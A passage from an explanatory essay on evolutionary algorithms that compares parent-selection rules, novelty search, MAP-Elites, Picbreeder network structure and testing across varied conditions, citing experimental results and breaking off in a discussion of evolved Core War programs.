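Proportional selection usually works better when it favours high scores more strongly, but losing the best candidate now and then can be useful. Neumann, Oliveto and Witt discuss a score that rises with the number of ones in a string until two-thirds of the digits are ones, then drops sharply, and then rises again to its maximum. An elitist algorithm gets stuck at the edge of the drop because it always keeps its best string. With a small population and very strongly stretched scores, proportional selection sometimes loses that string,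 which lets it cross the drop and climb the other side.

Proportional selection has also done better in practice than theory suggests. Dang and colleagues point to a large literature in which it was at least competitive on practical optimisation problems, though not always the best choice. The theorem does not apply to programs that rescale their scores or carry the best candidates over unchanged.

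### Other ways to choose parents

Stochastic universal sampling, which James Baker introduced in the 1980s, uses the same wheel but spins it once with N evenly spaced pointers instead of N times with one. Each candidate then gets its expected number of copies, rounded up or down. In the four-string example, 11101 gets one or two copies, so it cannot be lost, and the risk of losing 10010 falls from 41 per cent to 20 per cent. The method reduces the effect of chance but does not change the selection pressure. An agent with half the wheel still gets half the places, and strings that score 101 to 104 still get about one place each.

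Rank and tournament selection use only the order of the scores, not their size. In a tournament of two among the four strings, the best becomes a parent with probability 7/16, and the expected gain is 0.625 with or without the extra 100. The designer sets the selection pressure directly by choosing the tournament size. *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties* (2026), for example, uses tournaments of three in a population of 40, which gives the best candidate a 7.4 per cent chance per draw, compared with 2.5 per cent under random selection.

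Both kinds of rule still judge each candidate by a single total. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) argues that roulette-wheel and tournament selection lose information when they add up the results of many test cases, and often discard candidates that excel on the difficult ones. To choose a parent, lexicase selection instead takes the test cases one at a time, in random order. It keeps only the candidates that do best on the first case, then only those of them that do best on the next, and so on. If several remain after the last case, it picks one at random.

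Suppose that 99 of 100 agents pass only the first nine of ten test cases, and one specialist passes only the tenth. Each of the 99 scores 9, and the specialist scores 1. The specialist can expect about 0.1 places among 100 parents under proportional selection, and practically none with tournaments of three. Under lexicase selection, the specialist wins whenever the tenth case comes first. This happens one time in ten, so it can expect ten places.

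### The same score with a different rule

In *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming*, Boldi, Bao and colleagues (2023) came close to testing the selection rule on its own. They evolved short programs to solve six programming problems, with 50 runs per problem, 200 training cases and a population of 1,000. A run counted as a success only if it produced a program that passed every training case and then all 1,000 held-out cases.

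They also tried random down-sampling, which scores each generation on only ten randomly chosen training cases and uses the saved computation to run more generations. The fitness sharing in the table gives programs extra credit for solving cases that few others solve, then selects parents by tournament.

| Selection rule | Successes in 300 runs, all cases | Successes in 300 runs, random down-sampling |
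|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0 | 25 |
| Tournament of 30 | 16 | 118 |
| Fitness sharing with tournaments of 30 | 16 | 83 |
| Lexicase | 71 | 154 |

The selection rule matters here, and weak selection pressure seems to be part of the problem. Without down-sampling, tournaments of two succeeded in 1 of 300 runs, tournaments of five in 7 and tournaments of ten in 15. But the larger tournaments still succeeded less often than lexicase selection, and Boldi and colleagues attribute this gap to lexicase's ability to keep the population diverse.

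The zero for proportional selection needs careful interpretation. The experimenters converted each program's total error e into a fitness of 1/(1 + e), which gives errors of 100 and 101 almost the same fitness, so proportional selection might have done better with a different conversion. A failed run may also never have passed the training cases, in which case it is not evidence about generality. The held-back cases were new inputs to the same problem, a much smaller change than moving a robot to another building.

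Diversity is easier to measure on artificial tasks. *Diagnostic metrics for characterizing selection schemes* (Hernandez, Lalejini and Ofria, 2022) introduces a set of them called DOSSIER. Each candidate is a list of 100 numbers, and every run lasts 50,000 generations with a population of 512 and mutation only. In one task a candidate can be good at only one of 100 traits, so a population can cover many traits only by keeping many kinds of specialist. Every run with tournament selection or truncation selection (which breeds only from the top few) ended with a single trait fully developed in the entire population, while lexicase selection kept many.

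Another DOSSIER task has 100 paths that look alike at first, but only one leads by steady improvement to the highest score. Tournament and truncation selection settle on one path early, with about a 1 per cent chance of choosing the right one. A few of their runs did well by luck, while lexicase selection did well consistently, but no selection rule reached the highest score in the time allowed.

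These experiments did not include plain proportional selection, but they are evidence against the idea that it is the main cause. Tournament selection eliminates the scaling problem, yet it still lost all the alternatives. When the path to better scores led through worse ones, lexicase selection did worse than every other rule and no better than random selection. The most successful rule there was a form of fitness sharing that divides a candidate's score by how crowded its surroundings are, then chooses parents by stochastic remainder selection, a less random version of proportional selection.

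Recent comparisons on practical problems in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data, also favour lexicase selection, but by a smaller margin. In *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression* (2026), lexicase selection beat one kind of tournament selection on 13 datasets and lost on 5. In *Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI*, Hernandez, Chang and colleagues (2026) let a language model choose and program the selection rule. Their strongest setup consistently chose a version of lexicase selection that tolerates small differences in error, and it generally outperformed tournament selection on six problems. They also describe an earlier comparison by Geiger and colleagues of 18 configurations, including proportional selection, on 26 problems. The same tolerant version, combined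 with random down-sampling, performed best.

In *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms*, Opris and Antipov (2026) studied an algorithm that selects the two most dissimilar strings in the population as parents. The search must get from strings with k zeros to the string with none, and everything in between scores worse. The algorithm needs on the order of k·4^k·n·log n evaluations for strings of n digits, whereas the best known bound for comparable algorithms without a way to protect diversity contains the term n^(k−1). For n = 100 and k = 5, ignoring constant factors, these expressions come to about 3 million and 100 million.

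### What current systems use

Karimpanal's description of the traditional algorithm, with parents chosen in proportion to their scores, is somewhat dated. Boldi and colleagues describe tournament selection as the standard choice, but say that proportional selection remains common, often as part of a more elaborate procedure.

In many of the newest systems, a large language model replaces random mutation by editing the parent programs. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a random choice of parents that favours higher scores, with separate subpopulations to maintain diversity. According to *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026), many systems mix simple strategies, such as picking any program at random, picking the best, or picking at random from the top few.

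*Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) keeps every valid program, whatever its score, and chooses a parent by drawing a random number for each program from a distribution that depends on its normalised fitness. It also shows the language model two other programs, favouring those with high ranks. Neither step uses raw scores, so adding 100 to every score should not affect either choice.

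The choice of parents still affects how well these systems work. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) compared three strategies on a circle-packing problem. A weighted random choice of parents did better than always taking the best program so far or always starting again from the original program.

Even so, a population can lose its variety for reasons that no selection rule controls. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) notes that language models have repeatedly been observed to push programs towards particular structures when editing them, and studies those edits without selection.

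### A better rule follows the same score

Better selection rules find high scores faster and preserve more alternatives, but they do not change how the score is defined. The table illustrates this with the four robots from the discussion of the Price equation. It gives the expected averages for the selected parents when more general robots score lower and when they score higher.

| Selection rule | Fitness | Generality, if it works against the score | Generality, if it goes with the score |
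|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Proportional, with 100 added to each score | 2.51 | 3.49 | 3.51 |
| Proportional | 3.00 | 3.10 | 4.00 |
| Tournament of two | 3.13 | 3.00 | 4.13 |
| Proportional, with stretched scores (3^g) | 3.55 | 2.50 | 4.55 |

The selection rules that raise fitness most also change generality most, in whichever direction the score pushes it. When the score penalises generality, roulette-wheel selection preserves more of it because the selection pressure is weak, and correcting that weakness makes the agents narrower.

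Automating the choice of selection rule does not avoid this problem. Frans, Soros and Witkowski (2021), in *Selecting for Selection*, evolved small neural networks that decide which candidates survive, using information such as fitness, age and how unusual each candidate is. The best networks favoured unusual candidates early in a run and high scorers later, but the experimenters still judged each network by the average fitness of the final population. *EvoX* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite the selection strategy during the search, and likewise judges each strategy by how much it improves the best solution.

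The selection rule can therefore explain one kind of narrowness. A general method, such as steering by sensors, may score lower at first than a specialised one. If the general method would eventually have scored higher, it was lost because the selection rule filled the population with early leaders, and lexicase selection or fitness sharing might have preserved it.

Proportional selection cannot explain why agents lack an ability that the score never rewarded, such as coping with wet floors when every test floor is dry. Roulette-wheel selection, tournament selection and selection by ordered test cases all depend on test results, so none of them can favour an ability that doesn't change those results.

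## The view that any fixed objective misleads the search

The selection rules compared so far all select for the same score and differ only in how well they raise it. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued in *Abandoning Objectives* that selecting for the score is often itself the mistake. A fitness function that measures closeness to a goal rewards agents that resemble the goal. But the intermediate agents that could lead to a solution, which they call stepping stones, may not resemble the goal at all. They give the example of a Chinese finger trap, where you have to push your fingers together before you can pull them free. They expect the problem to get worse with more ambitious goals, because people know less in advance about the steps that lead to them.

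### A wall in front of the exit

Suppose a robot starts in a large room with the exit 10 metres straight ahead. A wall crosses the direct route 8 metres from the start and extends 4 metres to either side. The robot's fitness is 12 minus its final distance from the exit in metres.

| Where the robot stops | Distance from the exit | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, (0, 0) | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Against the wall, (8, 0) | 2.0 | 10.0 |
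| Halfway to the end of the wall, (8, 2) | 2.8 | 9.2 |
| At the end of the wall, (8, 4) | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Just round the corner, (9, 4) | 4.1 | 7.9 |
| At the exit, (10, 0) | 0 | 12.0 |

A robot that drives straight ahead scores 10 and cannot improve in small steps, because moving along the wall takes it further from the exit. A mutant that follows the wall to its end has most of what it needs to get out, but it scores only 7.5. To beat the stuck robot, a mutant would have to round the corner and come back to within 2 metres of the exit in one generation.

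This is deception, where improving the score leads the search away from the best solution. A better selection rule doesn't remove it. Tournament selection picks the stuck robot over the wall-follower whenever the two are compared, and elitism ensures that the stuck robot survives. Lexicase selection has only one test case here, so it also picks the stuck robot.

A designer who knew about the wall could instead measure the shortest walkable route to the exit. Every step towards the end of the wall would then raise the score, so a fixed objective does not have to mislead the search. But this one works only because the designer already knows the way out, and nobody has the equivalent knowledge for a difficult problem such as walking on two legs.

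It is harder to say how often real problems are deceptive. David Goldberg's original 1987 definition covered problems in which short pieces of a string score well separately but do not combine into the best string. Lehman and Stanley more loosely call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. Chasing the score therefore fails on deceptive problems by definition, but this leaves open how many problems are deceptive. They acknowledge that some researchers say the field has exaggerated the importance of deception, while others say every challenging problem has some.

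### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal when choosing parents and favours agents that do something new. It needs few changes to an ordinary evolutionary algorithm.

1. Run each agent and record its behaviour as a list of numbers, such as the coordinates of the place where it stopped.
2. Measure how far this behaviour is from those of the other agents in the population, and from an archive of behaviours that were new when they first appeared.
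3. Take the average distance to the k nearest of these. This is the agent's novelty.
4. If the novelty exceeds a threshold, add the behaviour to the archive.
5. Choose parents by novelty instead of fitness, and apply crossover and mutation as usual.
6. Check whether any agent has reached the goal, but only to decide when to stop.

In symbols, the novelty of a behaviour x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μ_i)

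where μ_1 to μ_k are its k nearest neighbours and dist is whatever measure of difference the designer chooses. The table applies this to five robots in the room with the wall, with k = 2 and ordinary distance in metres. In the last column, the archive already contains two earlier robots that stopped at (0, 0) and (0, 1).

| Where the robot stops | Fitness | Novelty without the archive | Novelty with the archive |
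|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (8, 1) | 9.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| (7, 0) | 9.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| (8, 4) | 7.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| (0, 0) | 2.0 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

Without the archive, the most novel robot is one that never moved. With the archive, which includes earlier robots that stood still, the robot at the end of the wall ranks first. The three robots crowded around the dead end rank low for novelty, although they have the best fitness. Once more robots have reached the end of the wall, that place becomes less novel too, and some of the places still unvisited are on the far side.

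Lehman and Stanley argue that a search for new behaviour need not wander forever among pointless variations, because there are far fewer behaviours than agents. Many different networks, for example, drive a robot to the same spot. They also used NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), an algorithm that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds units and connections, so simple behaviours tend to come first. A two-legged robot soon runs out of simple ways to fall over and eventually has to take some steps to do anything new.

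### Two mazes and a walking robot

To test the idea, they ran NEAT in two simulated mazes, selecting for either fitness or novelty. The robot had six sensors for the distance to nearby walls and four that indicated the direction of the exit. Its fitness depended on its final distance from the exit, and its behaviour was defined as the place where it stopped. Both mazes had dead ends close to the exit, but in the harder one the robot had to pass through regions of much lower fitness to get out. Each method had 40 runs per maze, each with up to 250,000 evaluations.

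The walking task used a simulated two-legged robot with six controllable joint movements. Its only inputs were two sensors that detected whether each foot was touching the ground. Fitness was the square of the distance the robot covered in 15 seconds, and its behaviour was described by its position at each second. Each method had 50 runs.

| Result | Selection by fitness | Selection by novelty |
|---|---|---|
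| Easier maze: successful runs | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Easier maze: average evaluations needed | 56,334 | 18,274 |
| Easier maze: average connections in the solution | 66.7 | 24.6 |
| Harder maze: successful runs | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Walking: average distance | 2.88 m | 4.04 m |
| Walking: best distance | 6.8 m | 13.7 m |
| Walking: average connections in the best network of each run | 272.9 | 87.5 |

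They also tried choosing parents at random, which solved the easier maze in 21 of 40 runs and the harder one in 4. Fitness did no better than random selection in the harder maze, succeeding in 3 runs according to one part of the paper and 4 according to another. In the walking task, more than 40 per cent of the fitness runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps, while 80 per cent of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait.

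The comparison is fair, since both methods used the same settings within each task and calculated their scores from the robot's position. Lack of diversity is not an obvious explanation either, because NEAT already includes fitness sharing, which did well in some of the experiments on selection rules. But NEAT's version protects networks with unusual structures, and two such networks can still drive into the same dead end.

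### The description of behaviour is hand-written too

Novelty search has no goal, but someone still has to decide what counts as a behaviour, and Lehman and Stanley say that this choice, like a fitness function, must suit the task. In the maze they chose the robot's final position, which is also what matters for reaching an exit. When they described each robot by its fitness instead, so that robots equally far from the exit counted as the same, novelty search solved the harder maze in only 11 of 40 runs. A useful robot could then fail to count as novel because it had stopped at the same distance from the exit as a robot in a dead end on the other side of a wall.

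Other changes to the description mattered less. One version divided the maze into a grid and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. With only 16 squares, the search needed an average of 117,107 evaluations, about three times as many as before, but it still did much better than selection by fitness. Another version recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, which gives a description of 400 numbers. Performance did not fall significantly, so a long description does not by itself make novelty search fail.

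Removing two of the maze's outer walls let robots drive off into the empty space outside, where they could reach somewhere new by going in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search solved this version in 5 of 100 runs, and selection by fitness solved it in 2. Novelty search therefore seems to work when the surroundings make it difficult to do something new without also learning something useful. One proposed remedy is to count agents as novel only if they meet some minimum requirement.

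These results only partly support Karimpanal's argument. They support the idea that an explicit goal can hold a search back, but not the idea that a designer can leave everything to the agents' surroundings, since Lehman and Stanley wrote the description of behaviour and gave the robot sensors that point to the exit. They also warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better, because it does not reward improving a solution once it has found one.

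### Keeping the best of each kind

One compromise is to reward both novelty and fitness. Lehman and Stanley describe Jean-Baptiste Mouret's repeat of the maze experiment, in which novelty alone found solutions fastest but novelty combined with fitness found more exact ones. Cowan (2021), in *Strategies for Evolving Diverse and Effective Behaviours in Pursuit Domains*, tried a similar combination on simulated predators that each had to catch as many of 20 prey as possible. He was interested in video game opponents, where fitness alone tends to produce a chaser that always heads straight for the player. He scored each predator on its captures and on how much its behaviour differed from others' on four measures, and found a weighting that produced both varied and effective predators.

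Quality-diversity methods keep the two kinds of score separate. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The designer chooses a few measurements of behaviour and divides their ranges to form a grid of cells. Each cell holds the fittest agent found so far with that behaviour. The program repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, mutates a copy of its agent, runs the mutant and works out which cell it belongs to. It stores the mutant there if the cell is empty or holds a less fit agent, and otherwise discards it.

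In the room with the wall, the cells could be squares of floor. Robots would compete on fitness, which could measure something like energy use, only with others that stop in the same square. The robot stuck against the wall and the robot at the end of the wall would occupy different squares, so both could survive and either could become the parent of the next mutant. Selection would still favour good solutions, but the fitness score would no longer determine which kinds of agent survive.

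The designer now has to write both a fitness function and a description of behaviour. The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of measurements. With ten divisions per measurement, two measurements give 100 cells and six give a million.

A collection of this kind can be useful when conditions change. In *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (2015), Antoine Cully, Clune and colleagues used MAP-Elites in simulation to generate thousands of gaits for a six-legged robot. After they damaged one of its legs, the robot tried gaits from the collection and in less than two minutes found one that worked. The generality lies in the collection and the procedure for searching it, and any single gait may be as narrow as before.

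### Moving the robots to a new maze

In the 2011 experiments, the robots evolved in a maze and then had to solve that same maze, so the whole comparison took place inside the test conditions S. The results show how often the search reached the goal. They don't show whether the robots could generalise. Novelty search's smaller networks might cope better in other conditions, but a small network can also store a fixed sequence of turns.

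The Price equation implies that selection for novelty should raise average generality if the robots that stop in unusual places also tend to do well in other buildings. That tendency is plausible in an enclosed maze, where a robot needs some skill at avoiding walls to reach a new corner, but much less plausible in the maze with two walls missing.

In *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration* (2014), Velez and Clune evolved robots in one maze and moved them to others to test whether their skills carried over. Robots evolved for novelty explored more of the new mazes than random controllers did, and a fresh novelty search in a new maze went faster when it started from them. But they showed no significant advantage over robots evolved in the original maze under an ordinary fitness function, which also carried some skill over. The result covers only one type of task,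 but it does not support the claim that dropping the objective produces more general agents.

### Picbreeder and the pictures nobody could breed twice

A second line of argument holds that a fixed objective also damages an agent's internal workings, even when the agent reaches the goal. It began with Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents, and received a set of offspring. Visitors could publish a picture for others to breed further. A small neural network generated each picture. It took the coordinates of a point and its distance from the centre, and returned the shade or colour to put there. NEAT mutated the networks.

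The site as a whole had no goal, yet its visitors found pictures that look like butterflies, cars and faces. The most famous is a skull, which took 74 generations. Its ancestors included images resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the people who chose them were not trying to make a skull.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, made each of six Picbreeder images the goal of an automatic search that used the same algorithm and kind of network as Picbreeder. Fitness measured how closely a candidate matched the target, point by point. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with a population of 150.

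| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Connections on Picbreeder | Runs that matched it | Average connections in matching networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 5 | 14 of 20 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 7 | 11 of 20 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 16 | 1 of 20 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 12 | 0 of 20 | none |
| Butterfly | 90 | 75 | 0 of 20 | none |
| Skull | 74 | 57 | 0 of 20 | none |

The skull's lineage took about 1,100 images (74 generations of 15), while each automatic run could examine up to 4.5 million. Woolley and Stanley think the search failed because early ancestors of, say, the eye look nothing like an eye, so a search with a better measure of resemblance would reject them even more firmly. They explain the larger networks similarly. A search that rewards each small improvement in resemblance adds a bit of structure for each one and ends up with a patchwork.

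The patchwork explanation fits the two simplest targets best. It does not explain the failures on the skull, because those searches never built enough structure. None of the final networks displayed has more than 29 connections, about half as many as the original.

Comparing Picbreeder's successes with those of the automatic search is also a problem, because Picbreeder's visitors had to find something interesting, whereas the automatic search had to find one particular picture that somebody had selected after it was bred. Similarly, dealing a shuffled pack of cards always produces some order, but you could deal for the rest of your life and not get that order again. Woolley and Stanley accept that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. They answer that one should judge Picbreeder by how steadily it produces interesting pictures, not by its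 ability to repeat one. That is reasonable if you want variety, but not if you are an engineer who needs a robot to do something specific, such as leave a building.

Evolution on Picbreeder relied on human judgement. People chose the parents in every generation, and they are good at noticing symmetry and faces. But the search had no fixed goal.

### The same picture from two different networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared the inside of the skull network with that of a second network with the same layout. They gave the second network random weights and trained it to draw the same skull by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method in deep learning, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The two networks' pictures are practically identical. The networks' insides are easy to compare because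 the inputs are positions in the picture, so the output of every internal unit can also be drawn as a picture.

In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained copy, the earlier layers are a disorderly patchwork and symmetry appears only at the final output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the copy distorts the whole face. Kumar and colleagues call the Picbreeder network's structure a unified factored representation, meaning that the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. They call the copy's structure a fractured entangled representation.

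This is good evidence about internal structure, but it cannot show a difference in generality, because the two networks give practically the same output at every position in the picture and there are no new positions on which to test them. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that fractured structure could harm generalisation, creativity and later learning. Their examples from language models are weaker evidence. GPT-3, a model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They note that such signs can disappear in larger models, although the internal problem may remain.

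The experiment also does not isolate the fixed objective as the cause. The two skull networks differ in whether they had a fixed target, but also in whether evolution or gradient descent set their weights and whether their structure grew gradually or was there from the start. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution towards a single fixed target to produce fractured networks too, and the oversized networks from the earlier experiment are consistent with that. Kumar and colleagues also say they are not claiming that Picbreeder's way of searching is superior.

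### Later work on fractured networks

One theoretical response, *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), describes the hypothesis in terms of cause and effect. Two networks can agree on all observed data and still disagree when someone intervenes to change part of the process. On this account, ordinary test scores would miss the problem, and finding it would require changing the conditions.

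*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) ran Picbreeder again with AI models that can interpret images in place of the human visitors. This process also produced a skull. Its network was much less fractured than the ones from gradient descent but less tidy than those from human visitors, with no neat controls for opening the mouth or the eyes. This suggests that the worst fracturing can be avoided without human visitors, though it does not explain why their networks were tidier.

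*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026), by two of the researchers behind the 2025 paper, is the most direct test of whether structure affects behaviour. It examines how much a network forgets when it learns something new. Lehman and Stanley trained each network to change one part of a picture, such as opening the skull's mouth, then to change it back, and repeated this 30 times. They then measured the damage to the rest of the picture, which was not part of this training. The Picbreeder networks forgot less than conventionally trained ones on all four changes that suited their structure. When the task was to paint an X on one side of the skull, the rest of the picture was badly damaged in every network.

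Internal structure can therefore affect behaviour, at least in small networks and for changes of the right kind. But keeping old knowledge during further training is different from performing well in new conditions. The paper comes closer to generality with the function |x|, which makes negative numbers positive. A hand-built two-unit network computes it correctly for any number, whereas most networks trained on examples between −1 and 1 go wrong outside that range. However, the person who built the two-unit network already knew the function. The same examples also fit a zigzag that rises and falls forever, so an equally tidy network could have learned the zigzag and been wrong everywhere outside the range.

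The same experiments are also evidence against blaming an objective merely for being fixed. Lehman and Stanley reduced forgetting in networks trained by gradient descent by adding a second term to the quantity that training minimises. For a butterfly, a term that rewarded symmetry inside the network cut forgetting by 47 per cent, while a term for the wrong symmetry made it worse. The objective was still fixed and hand-written, and the improvement came from a person knowing which regularity to put into it. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), which Lehman and Stanley wrote with Thomas Sheppard and Alon Albalak, proposes another added term meant to produce Picbreeder-like structure.

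## The view that the test conditions are too narrow

Lehman and Stanley tested their maze robots in the same maze where the robots had evolved, which was normal practice. Pinville, Koos and colleagues (2011) reviewed twelve studies, including that one, in *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*. Six of the studies scored each controller (the program that steers the robot) in a single condition, and none used more than ten. On the view that the test conditions are at fault, using so few is enough to explain narrow agents, and the remedy is to keep the fitness function but score agents in a wider range of conditions.

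### What a score measures

Let f(x, e) be the score of agent x in environment e. The designer would like to know the agent's true performance,

G(x) = E[f(x, e)]

where E stands for the average over all the environments in which the agent might have to work, each weighted by its probability. No program can run an agent in all of them, so it uses the average over a sample of k environments:

F(x) = (1/k) · Σ f(x, e_i)

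F can differ from G because the sample leaves out part of the range, as when all the test floors are dry. A larger sample of the same kind won't fix this. F can also differ from G when the environments are drawn from the right range, because a few of them may happen to suit a particular agent.

This luck averages out to zero for an agent picked in advance, but not for the winner of a comparison, because lucky candidates are more likely to win. Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally good, and each one's score in a random environment is normally distributed around its true performance with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from that distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so with k = 1 the winner looks about 32 points better than it is. Averaging over 25 environments divides the standard deviation by 5 and reduces the overstatement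 to about 6.5 points.

Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If true performance also follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 5, the genuine share of the lead is on average

5² / (5² + 10²/k)

which is 20 per cent for k = 1 and 86 per cent for k = 25. Testing in more environments costs computing time, however. The table assumes that the designer can afford 1,000 test runs in total and has to divide them among the candidates. Both leads are over the average candidate.

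| Environments per candidate | Candidates tested | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 36.2 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 100 | 14.8 | 10.6 |
| 25 | 40 | 11.6 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 7.8 | 7.5 |

Testing every candidate once produces the highest score but the smallest true lead. Testing ten candidates 100 times each gives an accurate score but leaves too few candidates to choose from. With these numbers, the best compromise is to test each candidate in about ten environments.

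### Selection of the luckiest

The table covers a single choice, but luck can do more damage over many generations. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a mathematical model of biological evolution. Each of N young individuals inherits its parent's genetic fitness, slightly changed by mutation. Its success in life is that genetic fitness plus a random amount that it cannot pass on. The K most successful individuals become the parents of the next generation, so a smaller K means stronger selection.

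In simulations with 100,000 individuals, reducing the number of parents, K, sped up adaptation at first and then slowed it down. When very few individuals can reproduce, only those with exceptional luck are selected. The individual with the best genes usually has only ordinary luck, so it doesn't reproduce. With more parents, the best genes are passed on. If the noise is typically three times as large as the effect of a mutation, adaptation is fastest in theory when K is the square root of the population size, or 1,000 parents in a population of a million. This is a rough guide, because simulated populations approach the theoretical limit slowly. If the noise is smaller than the effect of a mutation, stronger selection keeps speeding up adaptation.

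An algorithm that scores agents in a few freshly drawn environments has much the same structure, with G(x) as the genetic fitness and the chance variation from the draw as the noise. Stronger selection rules, such as a large tournament, correct the weak selection pressure of the roulette wheel, but if the comparison holds, they could slow the search when each score is based on too few environments.

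In the model, an advantage gained by luck lasts for one generation. If a program instead uses the same building throughout a run, an agent that happens to suit that building passes the advantage to its offspring, and selection increases it over the generations. This is overfitting, which in machine learning means getting better at the training examples while getting worse at new ones.

### Robots in unfamiliar surroundings

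Many evolved controllers first encounter new conditions when they leave the simulator. A simulated robot may come to depend on a detail that the simulation gets wrong, such as how a sensor responds to a wall, and then fail on the real machine. Roboticists call this the reality gap. In the 1990s, Nick Jakobi proposed randomly varying whatever the controller should not depend on, so that no controller could benefit from it. In his 1997 method, as Pinville and colleagues describe it, the program scores each controller in ten conditions newly drawn from a very large set. A later approach, which *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) applies to walking gaits, combines simulation with tests on the physical robot.

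Pinville and colleagues compared Jakobi's method with four others on two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot at the foot of a T-shaped maze received two letters in turn, then had to turn left if they were A and X, and right otherwise. The conditions differed in maze size and in the robot's starting position and heading. All five methods used the same hand-written measure of success and also rewarded diverse behaviour. Each run had 3.8 million evaluations. The last column shows how many runs produced a robot able to solve at least 150 of 180 conditions.

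| Conditions in which the program scored each controller | Generations | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed | 19,000 | 0 of 20 |
| Ten, fixed | 1,900 | 6 of 20 |
| Ten, redrawn every generation (Jakobi) | 1,900 | 12 of 20 |
| All 180 | 110 | 1 of 20 |
| One, plus an estimate for the 180 (ProGAb) | 10,000 | 14 of 20 |

ProGAb, their own method, runs just one controller per generation in all 180 conditions. It estimates how the others would do there from the results of controllers it has already run, giving most weight to those that behave similarly. It uses this estimate as a second objective alongside the score in the single condition.

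Robots selected in one condition soon got full marks there, but in the median run the best robot solved only 3 of the 180 conditions. The median was 80 with ten fixed conditions, 153 with ten changing ones and 170 with ProGAb. The difference between fixed and changing conditions was not statistically significant. In another 180 conditions not used in selection, ProGAb's robots still solved a median of 150.

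These results are hard to reconcile with Karimpanal's claim that optimising a hand-written function inevitably reduces generality. The hand-written function stayed the same throughout, but generality rose from almost nothing to most of the range when the program took more conditions into account.

In the second, harder task, a robot had to find up to four balls in an arena and carry them to a basket one at a time. During evolution, the program could draw on 30 conditions, all in an arena of one size, with two starting positions and one heading. The final test used 600 conditions in a larger arena, with ten starting positions and four headings.

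| Method | Balls collected in the 30 conditions (median) | Balls collected in the 600 new conditions (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Jakobi | 2.13 | 0.74 |
| ProGAb | 2.63 | 2.23 |

Varying the conditions therefore did not prevent Jakobi's controllers from performing worse in tests outside the range of variation. ProGAb had the same 30 conditions available and its performance fell much less, so generality also depends on how the search uses the conditions. Both tasks ran entirely in a simple simulator without friction or slippage, so they did not test transfer to a real robot.

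### Programs that beat one opponent

Evolved programs need varied tests too, but they don't need every test in every generation. In the programming experiments described earlier, runs succeeded more often when each generation used only ten randomly drawn training cases. Boldi and colleagues also tried choosing the ten cases by running 1 per cent of the population on every case and then picking cases that different programs had solved. With lexicase selection, this raised the number of successes in 300 runs from 154 to 201.

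Redrawing the cases makes them harder to memorise, and researchers have long used it to reduce overfitting. But the smaller tests also allowed more generations, and the counts of successful runs don't show how much each benefit contributed.

Overfitting is easier to see in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer, and each tries to make the others crash. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write and mutate warriors, and MAP-Elites to keep the best of each kind. Its hand-written fitness function rewards surviving and outlasting the others. In a battle of N warriors over 𝒯 time steps, the warriors still running at each step share N/𝒯 points. In a duel, a warrior that eliminates its opponent halfway through scores 0.5 for the first half and 1 for the second, and the opponent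 scores 0.5.

They first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. For 96.3 per cent of the human warriors, at least one evolved warrior won or tied. But the average evolved warrior defeated or tied with only 27.9 per cent of the human ones, even though all of them were evolved with the same fitness function, which would have rewarded victory over any opponent.

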